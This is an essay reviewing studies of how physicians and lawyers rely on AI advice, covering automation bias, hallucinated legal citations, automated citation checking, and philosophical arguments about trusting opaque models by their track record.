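In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed a version of GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner and compared two ways of using it with 70 US physicians. One group saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other group wrote their own answers first, then saw the AI's analysis and revised. The system also produced a table of agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis.

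| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| LLM-trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% (derived) |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This makes sense if the AI was usually better than the physicians, because anchoring on it would then help more often than it hurt. When physicians answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects better when the AI is wrong.

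Everett and colleagues credit their design for the gain, because Goh and colleagues had used the same cases and scoring with an ordinary chatbot and found almost no gain. That may be right, but the participants in Everett's study also had more experience with generative AI. The 75% in the table comes from the first answers of the group that answered before seeing the AI. Some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at each case a second time.

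In the same trial, physicians who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the chatbot along with the case, which is the usual way of asking for a second opinion. The AI's answers shifted towards theirs, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where the AI went first. A physician who wants an independent opinion should write her answer down and leave it out of the prompt.

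### Pauses, training and traffic lights

Software could also force a pause, for example by hiding the advice for 30 seconds or by requiring a reason before the user can accept it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest testing such measures in future studies but did not test any themselves. A pause gives a physician time to think but no new knowledge. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that interventions aimed only at biases have had inconsistent results. A pause before every answer might also make people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect.

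Training in AI did not prevent the errors in the flawed-advice trial. It may have reduced them, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group. The other Pakistani trial had no untrained group either. Its large gain may owe more to the physicians' low scores without AI, which left plenty of room for improvement, than to their training.

Medical skill probably matters more, and heavy use of AI could erode it. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period may explain the decline, but if AI caused it, doctors who use AI would gradually become worse at catching its mistakes.

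The most promising remedy is to warn people about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

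A traffic light can help people judge which answers to trust, whereas a general accuracy figure can only raise or lower their trust in all of them. Qazi and colleagues tested the two together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The 7.6-point gain is also an average across sound and flawed recommendations, so part of it could have come from physicians following sound advice more often. The traffic light may work less well in practice, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has planted more easily than one they would have made themselves.

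### Outside medicine

None of these trials tested lawyers, judges, auditors or financial analysts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns psychologists about automation bias, but the trial it cites as a demonstration tested physicians.

*Check the box!* (2023) reports an experiment on choosing job candidates with the help of AI. Some participants were told that the system could make errors, and others that they were responsible for the decision. Those told about errors spent longer than the control group on one detailed view of the data (74 seconds, compared with 48), but only about half as long on the main detailed view (121 seconds, compared with 234). Telling people that they were responsible made little difference to either time. These figures measure how long people spent checking, not whether they caught the errors.

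Lawyers and bankers will probably also follow some wrong advice, because members of the public, medical students and physicians all have. How often they will is much harder to predict. The physicians had about ten minutes per case and no real patient to harm. A lawyer may have days to prepare a brief and an opponent who will look for mistakes in it, while an analyst may have only an hour to finish a report and no opponent checking it.

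## Can cited sources and checking replace insight into the model?

A lawyer who finds a chatbot's quotation in the original judgment doesn't need to know how the chatbot produced it, because she has checked it against a source the model did not write. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) applies this idea to deep research agents, AI tools that search for sources and write long reports. It proposes that every key claim link to specific evidence, that contradictions between sources stay visible, and that checking stay easy enough for people to do at scale.

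A check can replace insight into the model only if it is independent of the model, so asking a chatbot whether its own quotation is genuine does not count. The check also has to take less effort than doing the work without the tool, and whether it does depends on the task.

### Which answers are easy to check

| Task | How to check the answer | Effort compared with doing the work | What the check can miss |
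|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Search for the words in the original | Much less | Context that changes the meaning |
| Calculation | Redo it | About the same, but usually small | A wrong input or formula |
| Summary of a long file | Compare each statement with the file | Less for what is in the summary, about the same for what is missing | Facts the summary left out |
| Prognosis | Check the facts and studies behind it | No check can settle it in time | Whether it is right for this patient |

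A physician who redoes a tool's dose calculation saves no time on the arithmetic, but the check takes only a minute or two and would catch a slip like the tenfold error in Hambrick and colleagues' study. A prognosis cannot be checked when it is made, because nobody can look up whether a patient will survive. Even the outcome, once known, is poor evidence of whether "70%" was a fair estimate.

The summary is the most deceptive of the four because a reader can easily check what it says but not what it leaves out. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) distinguishes errors that are present in an AI-drafted document, such as a misquoted source, from omissions, such as a missed precedent that binds the court. A reader can find errors by comparing the document with the record. Nothing in the document points to an omission, so Williams concludes that the only way to find one is to redo the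 work.

A physician with a summary of a 300-page file can check for some omissions without reading the whole file, for example by searching it for "allergy", but a search finds only what the physician thinks to look for. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an attempt to have software point out omissions and unsupported claims.

### How a citation can fail

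The crudest failure is a source that doesn't exist. A quick search will usually expose it, along with citations that attach the wrong name to a real case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", when the case at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* But a failed search does not prove that a case is invented. In their test material, 132 genuine citations returned no result on CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

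A cited source can also be real but not support the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a report that put a billion-dollar AI investment by the accounting firm PwC at roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The cited source did not contain that percentage, which came from other documents that the agent had read but not cited. Someone who clicked the link would have found the right company and might have checked no further. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links and relevant sources can create a false sense of trust.

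How often a cited page supports the claim varies by tool and test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which the page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

An outdated source is harder to spot because it may once have supported the claim. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes an example in which the legal research tool Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. To catch the error, a lawyer would have had to read the case or look it up in a citator, a service that lists how later courts have treated a decision. The tone of an answer doesn't reveal such errors either. In a test on Indian law, *Can Legal AI Know When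 It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that models made confident errors about recent changes to statutes at rates of up to 31.7%.

Finally, a tool can leave out contrary sources. It might cite five genuine, current decisions and omit a sixth, from a higher court, that contradicts them. Checking the five would not reveal the omission. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that tests should also count omitted authority and check whether a source supports a claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date. A quick look reliably catches only the first of these failures, the invented source.

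### Physicians who could see the sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how cited sources affect medical decisions. They built CORA, a tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers questions and cites the passages it used. The 46 participating physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

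Accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong first answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

The researchers then split the cases by whether the physician had judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer. The rates in the table are the relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance defined earlier.

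| | Citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer about two times in three when a citation seemed to back a wrong answer, but almost never when no citation did.

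It was still reasonable to follow a citation that appeared supportive. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases with such a citation (84%, left-hand column), compared with 50 of 75 (67%) in the right-hand column. If anything, the physicians trusted CORA too little. The published counts imply that it was right in 87.5% of all the decisions, so they would have gained another five percentage points in accuracy by always accepting its answer. The citations raised average accuracy, but they also made some of the remaining errors harder to reject. In nearly half the cases where CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, at least one passage looked supportive to her.

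The size of this effect is very uncertain. The two groups for wrong advice contain only 23 and 25 decisions, and their 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% and from 79% to 100%. The researchers also did not assign the support at random. Physicians rated each passage after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage generously. The researchers told them to judge the two separately and repeated this above every rating, but that may not have been enough. If so, the ratings would partly reflect physicians' changes of mind rather than explain them.

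The trial also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed to the 11.8-point gain. Some of the gain may have come from the answers alone, or from thinking about each question twice. Kim and colleagues' experiment with members of the public included such a group, and found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when sources were shown. It is therefore too early to conclude that citations make people more likely to accept wrong answers overall.

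A more important limit for the proposal to replace insight with checking is that the trial tested how physicians respond to displayed evidence, which is less than a full independent check. Physicians saw only passages that CORA had selected, in which a language model had highlighted the relevant sentences. The researchers withheld the names of the sources and told participants not to consult anything else, so physicians could not have noticed that a guideline was superseded or looked for one that disagreed. All the questions also came from the 45.5% of a larger set for which CORA had classified its search results as sufficient. Still, the task was probably close to what a busy physician does with a chatbot's citations.

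Chanda and colleagues propose tests of tools that show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, and that require an explicit check before the physician changes her mind.

### Invented cases in court

Courts provide evidence from real work, since opposing lawyers and judges have reason to check a lawyer's citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge sanctioned two attorneys for a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Appeals courts quoted *Mata* in *Park v. Kim* (2024) and *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). Courts have called such citations "an abuse of the adversary system".

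The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, named after the usual term for false or invented AI output. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put its total at 712 decisions worldwide. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 2026 it listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from that year. The latest version of Williams's paper puts the count at over 2,293. Some of the growth comes from older cases added late, since 939 of Demir's 2,203 date from before 2026, more than the 712 reported at the end of 2025.

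In 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The true share may be higher, because a judge or opponent can discover an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to see that it was miscited. The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are.

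Many of the people responsible are not lawyers, but experienced lawyers make the same mistake. In Britain, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a Guardian report that guestposter (2026) quotes in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. By late October, Lee (2026) had counted 100 confirmed and suspected British cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

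Sanctions have become heavier. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports on a Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case over false citations, then ordered the attorney responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Lawyers who are caught don't always check more carefully afterward. Masnick, who writes for the news site Techdirt, describes lawyers for an American campaign group who had to correct a brief that cited fake cases and then submitted a corrected version containing more fake cases.

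Citation errors have not fallen steadily as models have improved. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. Early versions invented or mismatched about 25% of citations, compared with 1.23% for the best version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one bad citation at the mid-2024 rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, so the current rate could be quite different. Newer models in the test also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which adds to the work of checking.

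### How accurate are legal research tools?

Companies that sell legal research tools promised that retrieval from their own databases would solve the problem of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, was the first systematic test of that promise, using over 200 legal queries. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the queries, a range also reported in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time, and another of the company's products gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries. Both companies have since released new products, so these figures describe older ones.

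AI tools did better in a newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, and lawyers and librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The score combined accuracy, quality of sources and presentation. Four AI products scored 74% to 78%, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the three specialist legal products. The specialist products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources.

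The two tests used different questions and scoring, so the higher accuracy figures do not measure progress. Vals AI allowed vendors to withdraw before publication, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one vendor it tested. Lawyers may have lost points for shorter answers that left out elements the graders wanted. Even so, unaided lawyers scored lower than the AI tools, which makes it hard to justify rejecting legal research done with AI because it is imperfect.

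It doesn't justify skipping the check either. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions spanning more than one jurisdiction than on the rest. Demir also mentions a US federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on Westlaw's AI for points of law without checking them.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the net benefit of AI to lawyers will often be negligible because of the checking it requires. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, and AI output is unreliable and opaque, so the more they use it, the more they have to check by hand.

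Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers have always checked the work of juniors and experts, that editing an imperfect draft is faster than starting with a blank page, and that Yuvaraj offers no measurements of time. It also says that using a general-purpose chatbot for legal research is negligence, which is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's result in the Vals AI test. In a comment under the article, a lawyer with over 30 years' practice objects that invented cases create a new kind of work, because establishing that a case doesn't exist can take a long time. The lawyer adds that lawyers also need to check for what AI leaves out.

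Neither side has the timings to settle the matter, but the answer probably differs by task. A lawyer who needs ten precedents has to read them whoever finds them, so reading the ones a tool suggests adds no work. The tool saves her part of the search, though she still has to look for contrary cases. With a summary of a 300-page file, however, reading the file is the work she hoped to avoid. If she has to read it all to trust the summary, Yuvaraj is right.

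She can also check selectively. With a good database, she can quickly check whether each cited case exists, then read closely only the cases her argument depends on. The American Bar Association's guidance, as Williams describes it, allows less checking where earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Selective checking will miss some errors, so it makes sense only where the unchecked claims would do little harm if they were wrong.

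### Letting software do part of the checking

Software can already take over the easiest checks. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them using legal databases. All but the weakest model found more than 80% of the nonexistent and misnamed cases. An agent running GPT-5 also caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresentations of what a court decided. But it found only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack official page numbers, and only about 41% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 raised fewer false alarms, with 76% of its warnings correct, but it missed over a third of the errors.

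In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page, so access to the source was not a problem. Fourteen model configurations caught at least 93% of citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Models tended to accept a page that was on the right topic, much as Chanda's physicians may have done. Some of the altered pages may still have supported the claim, since legal analysts agreed with the intended labels in only 84% to 88% of a small sample.

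In an invented memo with 100 citations, five point to a page that does not support the claim. At Verma's rates for court opinions, the choice of checker would matter a good deal:

| Checker | Wrong citations caught | Correct citations flagged | Wrong citations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 2 | about 4 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | about 3 | about 12 | about 2 |

A lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would look up about 6 or 15 pages instead of 100, but two or three errors would remain. She might also become less careful with the unflagged ones. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, students missed more unsafe prescriptions when the software flagged the wrong medicine than when it gave no alerts.

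Two models can also check each other. Demir showed models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the court had cited, but removed the correct holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. Six inexpensive language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions instead of answering "none of these". Demir then accepted the best model's answer only when a different type of model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose the same one. This halved the wrong citations and sent the disagreements to a person. It also meant more human review, because the second type of model sometimes rejects every option even when one is correct. The most cautious one did so in 26% of the questions that contained the right answer.

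All three studies tested citations already on the page, and none tested whether software can find the contrary case that a brief left out. A lawyer could ask a second tool to search for one, but if it found nothing, she would have to trust that its search was complete.

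## Can it be responsible to rely on a tool that nobody can explain?

A professional can do little to check some answers, such as a prognosis or a report that no contrary cases exist, before she has to act on them. She can still ask how often the tool has been right on similar questions. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a good record is enough when nobody can explain how the tool works. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the issue and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Most of this debate concerns narrow-purpose medical software, such as tools that read X-rays, so its conclusions may not hold for a chatbot.

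### The case for relying on a track record

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for reliance in 2019. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, set it out before criticising it. In outline, it runs:

1. Evidence that an instrument gives correct results can justify using it, even if the user can't explain how it works.
2. Medicine already accepts this for treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without fully knowing why it works.
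3. Testing a model on cases with known answers can supply the same kind of evidence.
4. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it will harm some patients.

Suppose 1,000 patients at a hospital have cancer. An opaque model detects it in 90% of them and a transparent one in 85%, with the same number of false alarms. Choosing the transparent model means missing 50 more cancers. London also draws on medicine's bad experiences with convincing theories. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

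The comparison with drugs is the weakest part of the argument. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can fall when the cameras, records or patients change. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, give the example of Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred images. In clinics, where many images were blurred or dark, it often could not read them and became a burden to the nurses. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that not all medical tools are treated like drugs. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because someone has to know how it can fail.

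Blackman and Veerapen reply that a physician can compare her patient with the people in the model's training data, as she would with the participants in a drug trial, and that a model with a sensible explanation can also be wrong. Both points seem right, but they defend a narrower argument, in which good results support relying on the model only for tasks, patients and conditions like those it was trained and tested on.

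### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more developed theory of what a good record consists of. They call it computational reliabilism, and Durán had earlier worked it out with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. On this view, a physician may believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four indicators show whether a process is reliable. For software that calculates antibiotic doses, they might look like this:

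- Verification and validation: engineers check that the software solves its equations correctly, then compare its predictions with drug levels measured in patients.
- Robustness analysis: they change a simplifying assumption to see whether the recommended doses depend on it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful use: hospitals record where the software has worked and where it has failed.
- Expert knowledge: pharmacists judge whether the doses make sense.

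None of this requires anyone to follow the computation. Durán and Jongsma think trying to follow it would not help much anyway, because the usual way to explain an opaque model is to build a second model that describes it, and the user then needs a reason to trust that model. This is a good objection to many explanation methods, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough for a person to follow directly.

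The theory's phrase "most of the time" could mean 60% or 99.9%, and a physician needs to know which. Durán and Jongsma are also unclear about transparency. They first say that their theory does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they report that critics worried most about the merits of reliabilism, particularly as an alternative to transparency.

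Believing a result is different from acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm flags a premature baby as having a raised risk of sepsis. One physician gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both can believe the algorithm, but they can't decide which risk to take from its accuracy alone.

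### Could a transparent model do the job instead?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a model need not sacrifice accuracy to be understandable. She finds that simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones on data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests.

Her main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest.

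An algorithm found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Short lists also reduce clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

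Rudin proposes that no one should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her proposal is persuasive for predicting arrests, but a list of rules that answers yes or no cannot summarise a patient's file or draft a contract. Her other examples involve scoring systems and images. For open-ended text, language models that researchers have made easier to trace still perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, so no interpretable model performs as well as a chatbot.

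But many questions people ask chatbots are narrower than that. A physician who wants a dose for a patient with kidney failure can use a published table or a dosing calculator, and a banker can score a loan with a formula. Rudin's rule is a good reason to use such tools first. When none exists, the realistic alternative to the chatbot is the professional's own research, which is slower and also prone to error.

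### Hidden correlations and false reassurance

A model can score well in tests for a reason that will not hold outside them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. Its predictions could be accurate in that hospital but fail wherever priests visit at different times. Some models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on the patient's position or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image.

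More testing is a partial answer. If the X-ray models are tested in a hospital that marks its images differently, their accuracy should drop and reveal the problem. But a test on data with the same flaw won't reveal it, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show what went wrong. In both cases, researchers identified the cause by examining what the models relied on. Cinà and colleagues therefore see no need to choose between validation and explanation. They suggest that developers use explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a trial.

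This is a use for developers, who look at patterns across many cases. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help in this way but deny that they help a clinician with an individual patient. She usually can't tell whether the explanation makes sense for that patient, so she falls back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, for example, she may assume that the model recognised a kidney, when it may have reacted to something else in the same place. In an example from Rudin, the map of evidence that a picture of a dog shows a "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A clinician who saw only the husky map would find it reassuring. Boris Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

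Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. In a health record, each item has a clear meaning, so a clinician can judge whether a high glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction. The reasons a chatbot gives also have a clear meaning, but the physician can't tell whether they led the model to its answer. So the warning about false reassurance still applies to chatbots, except where the physician can check the stated reason against the patient or a source.

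### When the physician disagrees with the tool

A physician who disagrees with an opaque tool may be unable to say why she followed or overruled it, because she can't find out what its answer was based on, as she could by asking a colleague. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. A junior doctor recalled being "terrified" when a machine printed the name of a serious type of heart attack above a trace on which the doctor could see no sign of one.

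A reliabilist would tell the doctor to judge the tool by its track record. Suppose a physician is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a tool is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of questions, and the tool will be right in 69% of those disagreements (0.18 ÷ 0.26). Without further information, she should follow the tool whenever they disagree. But she would then be right 90% of the time, the same as the tool alone, so her own knowledge would not improve the accuracy of her decisions.

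To do better, she has to recognise when she is right and the tool is wrong, and knowing what the tool left out helps. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who doesn't know this may assume that the score already includes it, instead of considering it separately. With a chatbot, the physician can add the missing fact and ask again to see whether the answer changes, but she can't tell from this whether it changes by the right amount.

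The objection is therefore sound, but an explanation answers it only if it helps her tell good advice from bad. The trials give little reason to expect that most explanations do. Most of the interviewed clinicians were content not to know how future software reached its answer, provided it was accurate. Some said that their own judgement was a black box too, because experience had turned much of it into instinct.

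### What patients can ask for

Rueda and colleagues argue that accurate results are not enough when a decision gives one person something that another needs. They distinguish fair outcomes, such as getting the most years of life from a limited number of organs, from fair procedures, which require decision-makers to be open about their reasons, avoid bias and answer for mistakes.

To allocate livers for transplant, for example, many countries have ranked patients with a score based on three blood measurements. Britain's newer system uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, but each still has a known weight. Neural networks may better predict which transplants will last, but they don't show how much each fact counts. Even if the developers exclude gender and ethnicity, a combination of other facts may reveal them to the model. A patient who loses a place on the list may die, and has a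 strong claim to know that the reason was medical.

Supporters of accuracy can answer that a patient who dies because of a worse prediction has also been wronged. Rueda and colleagues accept that opaque models are sometimes justifiable. They are less troubled by a model that decides who gets a hospital bed first, when everyone will eventually get one, than by a model that decides who gets no bed at all. They also cite a study in which most members of citizens' juries preferred accuracy to explainability for kidney transplants, but the reverse in criminal justice. This suggests that people want reasons more for some decisions than for others, although popular preferences don't settle what is fair.

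For tools that advise on treatment rather than ration it, Durán and Jongsma argue that a physician has to explain the options and their risks to the patient, but not the algorithm. The physician can do this with an opaque tool, as long as it doesn't reduce the options to one. The patient can then weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, which the tool cannot do for her.

### A double standard?

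Defenders of opaque tools often complain that critics ask more of software than of people. Abgrall and colleagues note that a doctor's decision to admit someone to intensive care can rest on intuition or unconscious bias. Durán and Jongsma cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI should not have to meet a higher standard of transparency than people do, and that no one can effectively inspect human decisions.

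The complaint is fair if people are demanding a complete account of how a decision was made, since no doctor can give one. But people do not trust a surgeon only because of her explanations. Theunissen and Browning quote the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who traces patients' trust to years of training, certification, professional codes and oversight by peers. Applying the same standard to AI would mean asking for an equivalent of all these, not just an accuracy score.

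There are also reasons to treat doctors and AI models differently. One doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients, while a flaw in a widely used model can affect patients in thousands of hospitals on the same day. People also have a rough idea of what a qualified doctor can do. They would not expect someone who solves a hard pharmacology problem to get simple arithmetic wrong, as Claude did in Hambrick and colleagues' dosing study.

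### Explaining the institution instead of the model

Theunissen and Browning propose that hospitals and developers explain why a professional should rely on a tool, instead of how the tool reached each answer. This institutional explanation covers what the designers wanted the tool to do, on which patients and in which clinics they tested it, how they measured success, which clinicians they consulted and when they will test it again.

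In one anecdote, a woman had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when her doctors pressed her to have another round, because a model predicted that it would make the cancer less likely to return. They could not tell her how the model's developers had trained it, which cancers it predicted best or when anyone had last evaluated it. She needed that information and could have used it without understanding any of the model's computations.

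An institutional explanation can also prevent a misreading. One well-known model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction matched the outcomes because hospitals gave these patients more intensive care, but doctors thought it was absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A list of the most influential factors would have included asthma but not the extra care. A note that the predictions assumed patients would receive their usual treatment would have warned doctors not to send those with asthma home. The list would still have been useful, because it would have prompted someone to ask why asthma appeared to be protective.

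The justification for relying on a tool has to be kept up to date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although no one had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors knew little about the disease. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and it was no longer reasonable to use the model without testing it.

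Responsible reliance on such a tool should also include naming who answers for errors. Bleher and Braun (2022) list developers, vendors, hospitals and physicians among the candidates in *Diffused responsibility*, and warn that when many parties could be responsible, none may act. The developer also has an interest in how these questions are answered, so its description of its own safeguards is weak evidence unless outsiders can test the tool. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot may know little about how the developer built it.

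### Why generality weakens a track record

Reliabilism works best for a tool that does one thing. The four indicators are harder to apply to a chatbot than to a dosing calculator:

| Indicator | Dosing calculator | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Testers can cover the range of a few inputs | Testers can only sample from unlimited questions |
| Robustness analysis | Testers vary one input at a time | Wording, irrelevant details and the user's opinion can all matter |
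| History of use | One task, usually with a known version | Many tasks and versions mixed together |
| Expert knowledge | Pharmacists can review the formula and the doses | Pharmacists can review only the answers |

The first problem is that a general-purpose tool has no fixed task. In the invented hospital record from earlier, pharmacists agreed with 95% of a tool's answers about dosing, but with only 80% of those about kidney failure. On a ward where half the questions concern kidney failure, they would agree with about 88% of the same tool's answers. For a patient about to start dialysis, the record may contain no similar case. One answer belongs to many types of question, each with its own success rate, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing which rate to use. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

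A general-purpose tool accepts too many types of input to test them all. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient give just over a million combinations, and each can be worded in many ways. Still, a tool that has done well on 50 kinds of medical question will probably do better on the 51st than one that has failed on half of them. A good record across many tasks is therefore a reason to try the tool on a new one, but a poor substitute for testing it on that task.

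The record is weaker still if a vendor replaces the model without telling the hospital, because the old results came from a different model. A newer version may be worse at a particular task, as Liu and colleagues found with the citations in ChatGPT's legal drafts.

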